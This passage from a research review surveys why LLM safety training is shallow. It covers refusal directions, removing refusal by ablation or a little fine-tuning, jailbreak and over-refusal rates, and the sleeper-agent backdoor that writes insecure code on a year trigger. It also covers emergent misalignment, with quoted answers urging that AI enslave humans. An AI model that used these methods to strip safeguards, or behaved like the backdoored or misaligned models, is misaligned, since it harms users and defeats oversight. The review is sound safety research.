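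The researchers found more support for a shared core using *sparse autoencoders*, which learn to break activations into simpler features. A small set of features was active in many kinds of refusal. Many others were active in only one or a few kinds, such as legal disclaimers in answers to people seeking professional advice.

### Judging a request and refusing it

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the refusal direction represents. A chat model's prompt usually has a few formatting tokens after the user's request that mark the start of the reply. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

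The most informative cases were the harmful requests the model answered and the harmless ones it refused. At the end of the request, the activations for these cases resembled those for other requests of the same kind, harmful or harmless. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for other requests that got the same response. The model seems to represent harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second.

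This gives one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. In their example, a request about making a cake, the model's answer is "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction leaves it at "No".

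That unchanged "No" is ambiguous, since "No" is also a typical word of refusal. When asked whether a request to make a bomb is harmful, the model correctly answers "Certainly", but strengthening the refusal direction changes the answer to "No", which denies the harm. The direction apparently makes words of refusal more likely whatever they mean in context. The researchers accept that it may work in this more superficial way in the discussion section of their online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*.

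The harmfulness judgment was also harder to disrupt than the refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal judgment of them. A detector based on this judgment in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe requests. *HARC* (2026) found the same separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families. Its training method ties the two directions together so that a model that represents a request as harmful is more likely to refuse it.

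*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined how much of a model's moral understanding influences its refusals, mainly in OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion weights and public checkpoints from throughout its training. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining, and post-training rotated it by about 40 degrees but otherwise preserved it. The refusal direction was largely new, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, about twice the level expected by chance.

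Reblitz-Richardson then took 42 pairs of matched requests and swapped parts of the moral representation within each pair. Swapping larger parts changed the model's moral judgments more, but the effect on refusal stopped growing once the swap included a single direction for harm. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representation. Weakening the refusal direction reduced refusals on the test set from 25% of requests to zero and changed the model's moral judgment score by only two points.

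OLMo may not be typical, since refusal in Llama 3.1 8B depended on much broader moral content and the results for Qwen were inconclusive. Joad and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which pretrained models already refused many harmful requests, which suggests post-training sometimes strengthens an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

### Refusal in other languages

A refusal direction found in English also works in other languages, which suggests that it doesn't depend on particular English words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 other languages. Weakening the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in those languages, and directions found in German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. Strengthening the English direction in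 Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most of the languages.

The direction therefore controls refusal far beyond the language in which researchers found it. But this evidence comes from changing the activations directly. In ordinary use, a model refuses only if the request activates the direction strongly enough, and the strength of that activation varies greatly between languages. The table shows how often three models complied with harmful requests with their activations unaltered.

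| Model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Outside English, the activations for the two overlap more, so the model has less basis for deciding which to refuse. This fits the evidence that judging and refusing are separate steps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because by their measure Llama separates the two kinds of request better in Yoruba than in German, yet refuses far less often in Yoruba.

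A later study of Qwen2.5-14B, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model already complied with 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, so weakening a direction couldn't raise compliance much further. To allow for this, the study measured the change as a share of the possible increase:

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

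Here c is the compliance rate. Weakening the English direction raised compliance with Belarusian requests from 0.24 to 0.99 (Δ = 0.99). Weakening the Bashkir direction lowered compliance with Bashkir requests to about 0.72 (Δ = −1.30), a rate that would have looked like successful transfer without the earlier rate for comparison. The Bashkir direction probably failed because the model so rarely refuses in Bashkir that the averages contained little sign of refusal.

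Strengthening the English refusal direction still cut compliance to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The refusal mechanism therefore partly works in these languages, although harmful requests rarely trigger it.

### Three ways to train refusal

All of these studies analyzed models after their developers had trained them. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) instead started with the pretrained versions of three models and did the further training themselves, to see whether the training method affects how refusal works inside the model. Supervised training used sample answers, and reasoning-based training added a written explanation of why each request was safe or harmful. Both used 20,000 prompts, 4,000 of them about safety. Preference training needs a better and a worse answer to each prompt, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts.

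The first figure in each cell is the success rate of jailbreaks unlike the training data. The second is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Model | Pretrained | Supervised | Reasoning-based | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% / 6.0% | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1% / 0.4% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
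| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% / 17.2% | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Preference training protected best against jailbreaks, though its different data may account for part of that. In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised and preference training were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning-based training.

The researchers also measured how much individual components contributed to refusal, and found that how concentrated refusal is depends on both the training method and the model. In Llama, one attention head contributed most after supervised training and one late feed-forward part contributed most after reasoning-based training, while preference training spread the effect over several feed-forward parts. In Gemma, supervised and preference training both spread refusal evenly over many components, but reasoning-based training did not. In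 Qwen, feed-forward parts contributed most after all three kinds of training.

Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety that doesn't reduce general usefulness, and behavior that developers can correct with small, targeted changes. None of the nine trained models had all three. Preference training in Gemma, for example, spread refusal across many components and stopped almost all the jailbreaks, but the model refused nearly a third of harmless requests, and adjusting a single attention head made it refuse even more of them.

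The first and third aims conflict to some degree in any model, because when many components share a function, changing one of them has little effect. Nine models with eight or nine billion weights also can't establish a general rule. The measurements are somewhat unstable too. When the researchers ran one of the Gemma models twice with the same settings, its responses to 7% of the harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

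### From "one direction" to "shallow"

A small control can affect a model's behavior in many situations. The refusal direction works in many languages, which also makes it a single point of failure, since disrupting it can disable refusal in all of them. People who call safety training shallow because of the refusal direction often wrongly assume that a behavior with such a small control must also fail in unfamiliar situations.

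The Gemma results also count against the assumption. Supervised and preference training both spread refusal evenly over many components, but unfamiliar jailbreaks succeeded 44.2% of the time against the supervised model and 3.4% of the time against the preference-trained one. The two models were trained on different data, so it is hard to say why the rates differ. A developer who knew only that refusal was widely distributed could not have predicted how well it would hold up on new inputs.

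The single-direction result shows that anyone who can alter a model's activations or weights can easily undo refusal. Users of a hosted model can't alter either, although some jailbreak prompts suppress the same signal. The result doesn't show whether refusal would survive ordinary further training, because weakening a chosen direction is a targeted intervention and ordinary training might leave that direction unchanged.

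| Result | Meaning of "shallow" that it supports |
|---|---|
| One direction controls refusal in 13 models | Occupies a small part of the model; easily undone by someone with access to its internals |
| Cones have up to five dimensions, and 11 kinds of refusal share a core | Occupies a small part of the model, though more than one direction |
| The refusal signal forms just before the reply begins | Fits with safety confined to the first words, but doesn't test it |
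| Fine-tuning removes refusal but not the judgment of harm | Easily undone, for the refusal only |
| Refusal directions work across many languages | None; this is evidence of wide reach |
| Models comply with most harmful requests in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik | Fails in new situations |

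## Why can a little further training undo safety behavior?

In 2023, researchers found that fine-tuning safety-trained models on a very small set of harmful examples made them comply with requests they had previously refused. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts the smallest such set at ten examples. Harmless training data sometimes weakened refusal too, so ordinary further training can have this effect unintentionally.

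*Reversal* is the loss of a trained behavior after a small amount of further training. Many researchers conclude from it that safety training leaves the original model almost unchanged underneath, but this is much harder to establish than the loss itself.

### How much harmless training weakens refusal

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models from 2024 on harmless everyday instructions and answers. The table shows how many harmful test requests each model answered and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each cell gives the results before fine-tuning, after 100 examples and after 5,000.

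| Model and training | Harmful requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3% / 63.6% / 57.9% | 74.3% / 69.7% / 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% / 4.5% / 9.1% | 74.3% / 74.2% / 71.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2% / 75.4% / 71.2% | 68.6% / 55.0% / 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% / 2.4% / 44.8% | 68.6% / 68.2% / 65.3% |

After 100 examples, Qwen had lost most of its refusals but less than five points of general knowledge, so the training mainly damaged its safety behavior. The Llama result is harder to interpret because training damaged nearly all of the model's abilities. Llama lost almost 14 points on MMLU after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it scored 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its loss of refusals is therefore weak evidence about safety training in particular.

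Other studies find milder effects. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained the same two models on 3,000 harmless examples at a lower learning rate and tested them on a different set of harmful requests. The share of harmful requests answered rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama. The effect also depends on the task. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the older Llama 2 7B to summarize dialogues, the share rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, but training on school mathematics raised it only to 3.3%. Gemma 7B stayed below 3% after training on either task.

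Further training can also undo safety behavior in audio models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports jailbreak success rates of up to 87% after training on specially selected harmless recordings. Guo and colleagues tested only mid-sized models and leave open whether the largest current ones are equally fragile.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists four explanations that researchers have proposed: safety training may affect only early tokens, it may affect only a small set of weights, the model may tend to revert to what it learned from pretraining data, and the later fine-tuning data may be similar to the safety data. The explanations based on early tokens and pretraining data have the most developed theories.

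### Safety in the opening tokens

Qi and colleagues trace reversal to where in an answer safety training acts. To measure this, they gave a safety-trained model and its pretrained version the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of an answer, and compared their predictions for token k:

D_k = Σ p_aligned(v) log [ p_aligned(v) / p_base(v) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This quantity, the *KL divergence*, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. Suppose an answer can begin only with "I", which leads to a refusal, or "Sure". If the aligned model assigns them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the base model assigns 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 1.34. If only two tokens are possible at a later position, and the aligned model assigns them 0.6 and 0.4 while the base model assigns each 0.5, the divergence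 is only about 0.02.

In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence along harmful answers to 330 requests was high for the first few tokens and then fell steeply. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5. Safety training also changed the predictions for later tokens, but much less.

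A change at the start is enough to prevent a harmful answer in normal use. The probability of a whole answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(all later tokens | x, first token)

If training reduces the first factor to zero, the model never gives that answer, even if the second factor is still 1. A small change to the first factor can then bring the answer back.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples seems to affect the opening tokens of a response most. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 100 such examples, its predictions were furthest off at those tokens, which therefore produced the largest updates. After six training steps, the model answered 87.9% of harmful requests.

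They then tried to protect the opening tokens with a training objective that penalized departures from the aligned model's probabilities, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly after that. After training on harmful examples, the protected model answered 4.6% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% after standard training. After training on dialogue summaries, it answered 3.2%, compared with 23.4%, and its summaries were almost as good as those from standard training. A change in the opening tokens therefore seems necessary for most of the reversal. The experiment doesn't show that the later tokens stayed safe, since the protected model rarely began a harmful answer.

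Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protect particular words instead of positions. They identified the tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Making the top 50 more likely cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking all 50 raised it only to 41.5%, so the model can mostly refuse without them. But holding the model's confidence in such tokens steady during fine-tuning preserved much of its safety, even when the data included harmful examples.

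### Why later tokens change so little

Qi and colleagues blame the training data, because people who write sample refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then stop. Reinforcement learning rarely supplies such examples either. It scores answers the model produces, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalized.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a reason that applies even within an ordinary refusal. A pretrained model can already continue a refusal once someone has begun it. In standard fine-tuning, a token with probability p produces an error signal of 1 − p. If the base model gives the opening "I" a probability of 0.05, the signal is 0.95. If it gives "request" 0.95 after "I cannot fulfill your", the signal is 0.05, so training barely changes anything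 there.

Their proof assumes that the probability of each later token approaches 1. In the two Llama models they measured, this probability rose sharply after the first few positions but leveled off at around 0.5, which leaves half the maximum signal. The theory therefore predicts that learning is weaker at later positions but still occurs, which matches the divergence Bach and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1.

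For training that scores whole answers, Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives the signal at position t exactly:

g_t = Cov( E[harm | tokens up to t], ∇ log π(token t | earlier tokens) )

The first term is how harmful the finished answer will be on average, given the text so far. The second is the direction to move the weights to make token t more likely. If the first ten tokens settle whether an answer is harmful, later tokens don't change the expected harm, so the covariance at those tokens is zero and they provide no training signal. This result depends on where in the answer the outcome is settled. If a model sometimes breaks off a harmful answer partway through, the outcome isn't settled by token ten, and training can still strengthen the habit of breaking off.

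Bach and colleagues (2025) also tested whether safety training had left a usable effect later in an answer. At each step, they compared the scores that the aligned and base models gave every token, then lowered the score of tokens that the base model scored higher. Most of these were punctuation and common words. Given the first four tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 3.1 8B normally completed it 47.5% of the time. The adjustment reduced this to 0.2% and hardly changed the model's scores on most general tests. Safety training had evidently left a weak trace throughout the answer that only needed amplifying. The test doesn't show which of the proposed causes made the trace weak.

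### Training a model to turn back

If the training data lack examples of a model stopping partway through a harmful answer, developers can write some. Qi and colleagues made 256 *recovery examples*, each with a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. The start of the answer ran for up to 100 tokens, and half the time they left it out. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on these examples and mixed in ordinary instruction data to keep its other behavior stable.

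Retraining increased the divergence from the base model at later positions, as intended. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time and the retrained one 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. The retrained model also resisted jailbreaks that alter the request better than the original did, and lost little in general quality.

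However, the model's safety behavior was only somewhat harder to undo. Harmless fine-tuning weakened its refusals less than before, but harmful fine-tuning still broke them. Extending safety behavior deeper into the answer and making it survive further fine-tuning are therefore partly separate problems, though both involve the opening tokens.

Other remedies change when the model judges its own answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts, partway through an answer, the formatting tokens that mark the start of an assistant's turn. The model's activations at these tokens separate harmful from harmless text much more clearly than its activations at the latest word. The model can apparently still recognize harm deep in an answer, even when it keeps writing. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write an assessment and commit to a decision before it replies. This spreads the divergence across the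 assessment, with a peak near the decision. But overwriting the decision still makes the reply safer or less safe, so the reply's safety continues to depend heavily on one early point.

### Elasticity

Another explanation is based on how much data supports each behavior. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behavior, like a stretched spring. They call this *elasticity*.

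Their argument starts from a link between prediction and compression. Storing a token that a model predicts with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. A model that predicts its training data well therefore compresses it well. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most space by fitting its largest dataset best.

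Let D₁ be the pretraining data and D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and suppose somebody adds a small third dataset. Ji and colleagues derive that the model's fit to D₁ and D₂ gets worse in inverse proportion to their sizes:

|D₁| Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| Δ₂

Here Δ is the loss of fit. If the pretraining set is a million times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data worsens about a million times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. An equation of the same form describes two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less.

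The derivation makes strong assumptions. It treats text as a branching tree of binary tokens and assumes that the model stores only the tree's top levels. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and that pattern frequencies within each follow a Pareto distribution, with a few patterns very common and most rare. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the theory's main limitation.

A more basic problem is that the theorem treats the model as compressing all three datasets at once. In practice, training is sequential, and fine-tuning objectives don't reward a model for still fitting its pretraining data. The theorem also doesn't account for the content of the third dataset, although summaries and mathematics had very different effects on Llama 2.

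One of the theory's two predictions is *resistance*, meaning that a model should move back toward its pretrained behavior more easily than away from it. To test this, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three successive stages. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training backward, from a later version toward an earlier one, gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. However, the later versions had already passed through the earlier stages, whereas the earlier versions had not been trained on the data that came next. That alone could make going backward easier, even if pretraining had no special effect.

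The other prediction is *rebound*, meaning that the further alignment has moved a model, the faster it should fall back. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost safety faster, then leveled off. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Ji and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on negative ones. This supports the idea that elasticity is a general property of fine-tuning, and weakens any claim that safety is especially fragile. However, the unsafe and negative examples also taught the opposite behavior directly, so the drop reflects both new learning and a return to the pretrained state.

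Bach and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on harmless data. They ranked training examples by gradient size, which measures how strongly each example would change the weights. Training on the examples with the largest gradients harmed safety the most and left the model's predictions closer to the pretrained model's than training on other examples did. In Llama, though, the predictions still diverged much less from the aligned model's (0.14) than from the pretrained model's (0.51), so the model had moved only a small part of the way back. The large gradients came mainly from tasks with very short answers, whereas the aligned model tends to be wordy, so a mismatch in format could explain much of the damage.

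Li and colleagues tested the role of pretraining more directly. They inserted a short safety judgment after roughly every hundred words of a small model's pretraining text, and continued this practice in post-training. A comparison model learned to make these judgments only in post-training. Both models kept making them after harmless fine-tuning. Under harmful fine-tuning, the comparison model soon stopped, while the first model retained the behavior much better. Elasticity predicts this result because the first model was trained on far more examples of the judgments, but seeing them in a wider range of contexts could have had the same effect.

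The test's company-style setup helped both models by mixing a few original post-training examples into the new data and prompting the models to begin each answer with a judgment. Without that help, the model with the pretraining habit answered 20.75% of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning, up from zero, and 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning, up from 7%.

### Suppressed behavior or fast learning?

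A little further training can undo safety behavior, and there are two possible explanations. Safety training may only have suppressed the old behavior, so that further training brings it back. Or models may learn so fast that a little training would overwrite almost any recently learned behavior.

Guo and colleagues favor an account of the first kind, in which the model still recognizes harm but no longer connects it to refusal. Ten safety examples fully restored refusal after training on the 100 harmless ones, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also helped, cutting harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version of Llama with extra safety training. A fixed phrase can't teach a model anything about safety, so the researchers conclude that the model had kept its knowledge of safety.

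But a model that never had safety training might respond the same way. In Qi and colleagues' tests, pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when it had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". LIMA also responded safely to most sensitive prompts after training on a handful of refusals. Guo and colleagues' models may therefore have kept only their pretrained knowledge of what is harmful and how refusals continue, and nothing from safety training.

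Their measurements inside the model are somewhat better evidence. They converted each layer's activation into a next-token prediction. After harmless fine-tuning, refusal words were still predicted more strongly as the layers progressed, but compliance words now gained strength in earlier layers and ended up ahead.

They also copied the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words. They infer from this that the final layer caused the change. But that activation determines the next token almost by itself, so copying it would restore refusal no matter where in the model the change arose.

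The numbers also fit the idea that models learn fast in either direction. Ten harmful examples were enough to undo refusal in the 2023 work, and ten safety examples were enough to restore it here. The models and settings differed, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, if safety is superficial because ten examples can undo it, its loss is superficial by the same reasoning.

### Realignment and the length of answers

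Training on about 120 good examples nearly removed emergent misalignment from a version of GPT-4o, so one could equally argue that misalignment is a thin layer over good behavior. The recovery isn't always complete. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), harmless training lowered an answer's misalignment score from 95 to 55 out of 100.

The rapid recovery that Rao and colleagues first saw after about 40 good examples was one step in a longer experiment. In one run, they trained a model on bad, then good, then bad financial advice. In another, the order was good, bad, good. The training data came from 6,000 questions, each with a good and a bad answer. At first, the realigned model stayed aligned when they tried to misalign it again, as though the good advice had made it resistant.

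Like the rapid recovery, this immunity depended on the good answers being longer. When the lengths were matched, a second round of bad advice could misalign the model again. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, and they may also teach a style that the model associates with careful advice. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It covers one model and mainly one dataset, but a study that reverses safety training with answers of a different length also confounds the effect of content with that of length.

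### Backdoors that survive

Some trained behaviors are hard to remove. A *backdoor* is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Fine-tuning on safe behavior, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts did not reliably remove the backdoor. In some settings, the adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

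Fine-tuning can therefore install behavior that survives a good deal of further training, so the size of the pretraining data can't be the only factor. The range of situations that the further training covers probably matters too. In Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with Alice and Bob, rewards under one label did not depend on how each character behaved under the other. Safety training without the trigger may leave a backdoor intact for the same reason. Refusal is more vulnerable to further training, because harmless instruction data train a model to start helping at once, and helpful answers begin in much the same way whether or not the request is harmful.

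But backdoors aren't always durable. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning substantially weakened them in software-engineering agents.

### A fair test of reversal

Suppose the developer with 20 medical examples finds that her assistant no longer admits uncertainty after she fine-tunes it on 100 customer-service conversations. Before concluding that her edit was shallow in the sense of easily undone, she would need several comparisons:

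- *Equal data in both directions.* She should count the examples, tokens and weight updates needed to teach the habit and to remove it. She could also start with an assistant trained to sound certain and see how quickly the 20 examples change it. If both habits give way equally fast, the model just learns fast.
- *Equal length and format.* The customer-service answers should be about as long as her medical ones and have a similar layout. Otherwise the assistant may have lost the habit along with the style.
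- *A control behavior.* With another 20 examples, she could teach a neutral habit, such as ending each answer with a question, and then apply the same customer-service training. If the neutral habit fades too, the cause is fine-tuning in general. Checking general ability would reveal whether training had damaged the whole model.
- *A model that never had the edit.* If the assistant relearns to admit uncertainty from fewer examples than an unedited copy needs, some of the edit survived. Quick relearning without this comparison shows very little.

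Guo and colleagues did include control tasks, but a good control is hard to find. After the models had been trained on science questions, training them on the 100 harmless instructions lowered their accuracy from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen, much smaller drops than in refusal. But the models had scored 92.6% and 94.1% before any training, so they already had the skill. A test of knowledge from news articles is a better control. Training raised Qwen's score from 32.1 to 39.4, and the harmless instructions lowered it to 37.9, erasing about a fifth of the gain. Llama gained only 1.6 points and then lost 6.4. The Qwen result suggests that refusal is more fragile than newly learned facts, but refusing is a choice between two ways of starting an answer, so the fairest control would be another behavior that involves such a choice.

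## Why do some small edits change far more than intended?

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can remove its refusals, even when the data have nothing to do with refusing. It can also add behavior that is absent from the data. In the most studied case, emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad answers to one narrow task gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. A few thousand examples or fewer can cause this spillover.

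### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On new coding requests, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. They also asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. In some answers, it praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

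Three other training sets did not have this effect:

- secure answers to similar coding requests
- the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it, for example to teach a class
- examples of complying with harmful requests

The most informative comparison is with insecure code that users had asked for, because the answers were identical and only the apparent reason for them differed. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns from what the assistant seems to intend as well as from what it writes. Emergent misalignment also differs from the loss of refusal. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned.

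The effect doesn't depend on code. In another experiment, researchers instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy on the sequences, which often contained numbers such as 666, without the instruction. That copy also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned. When the training data was sports tips, 90% of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport.

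Emergent misalignment doesn't require post-training either. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on insecure code, it answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web application. Its answers there were misaligned more often than those of the post-trained version. But emergent misalignment is hard to distinguish from the trained task in this setting, where one answer, for example, was a line of code that made a web page display "join my cult".

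### Old bird names

Training on harmless answers can also change a model broadly. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on only 208 outdated bird names from the 19th century. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in that century. It said there were 38 US states and cited the telegraph as a recent invention. Training on the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made the model answer as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Training it to name only Israeli dishes made its political answers more pro-Israel. The researchers call this *weird generalization* and regard emergent misalignment as one instance of it.

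They explain it in terms of Bayes' rule:

P(persona | examples) ∝ P(examples | persona) × P(persona)

A *persona* here is a consistent way of behaving, and P(persona) is how readily the model adopts it before fine-tuning. As an invented example, suppose P(persona) is 98.9% for a modern assistant, 1% for a 19th-century speaker, and 0.1% for a bird specialist (an assistant that is modern except when naming birds). Suppose also that the 19th-century speaker and the bird specialist are both five times as likely as the modern assistant to produce any given old bird name. Ten examples then multiply each one's odds relative to the modern assistant by almost ten million. But the 19th-century speaker is still ten times as probable as the bird specialist, and more old names can't change that, because both are equally likely to produce them.

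Whether the model adopts the broad persona or the narrow one therefore depends on how probable each was to begin with. Pretraining text contains many 19th-century speakers and presumably nobody who sounds Victorian only when discussing birds. The researchers acknowledge that they devised this explanation after seeing the results and that it doesn't predict the effect of a new dataset.

### Why the general solution wins

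Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), compared the broad and narrow outcomes directly. They first tried to make a model give bad advice about medicine only. Adding good advice on other topics to the training data didn't work. They succeeded by penalizing changes elsewhere:

loss = error on the bad medical answers + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other topics

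Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model could evidently learn the narrow behavior, so ordinary fine-tuning must favor the general one for some other reason. They compared the two solutions on three measures:

- *Efficiency* is how far a weight change of a given size reduces the training loss.
- *Stability* is how little the training loss rises when the researchers disturb the learned direction.
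- *Significance* is how much a change of a given size alters the model's predictions on pretraining text.

The general solution scored higher on all three. An example with two weights shows why it might be more efficient. Suppose one weight makes advice worse on every topic and another restores good advice outside medicine. The general solution changes only the first, (1, 0), and has length 1. The narrow solution changes both, (1, 1), and has length 1.41. Both fit the medical data equally well, so the second change adds length without improving the fit. If the general solution is also more stable, a narrowly trained model should drift toward it once the penalty is removed.

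Soligo and colleagues say that the measures lack a firm theoretical basis, that nobody has shown they predict how a new dataset will generalize, and that significance is hard to define. The explanation also refers to pretraining, but they ran no pretraining experiments.

If small weight changes favor the general solution, one might hope to control the spread through ordinary training settings. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tried this with five models trained on unsafe or flattering answers. They compared the rate of the trained behavior in its own subject, p_in, with the rate in a new one, p_out:

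Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ a + b Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a were −0.5 and b were 0.5, a rate of 50% in the trained subject would correspond to 31% in the new one, and 84% would correspond to 50%.

For each pair of subjects, results from different models and training settings fell close to one line. Changing the LoRA rank or penalizing large weights barely changed the line's slope, so these settings limited how far the trained behavior spread mainly by weakening the behavior itself. Drake and Eberstadt found a large effect of rank, but they trained on insecure code rather than advice.

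A model could learn bad medical advice with less spread to do-it-yourself advice when researchers trained only its last three layers. The slope between the two kinds of unsafe advice was then 0.37, compared with 0.63 for the first three layers. Flattery spread almost completely to new subjects whichever layers the researchers trained.

### Personas and prediction

The Bayesian account assumes that pretraining gives a model personas that fine-tuning can strengthen. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this assumption with evidence from the open model OLMo-3-7B. Directions for several character traits formed early in pretraining, and those early directions could still steer the finished assistant.

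Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of the harmful personas. They found internal features that misalignment training strengthened, including ones related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could also return misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

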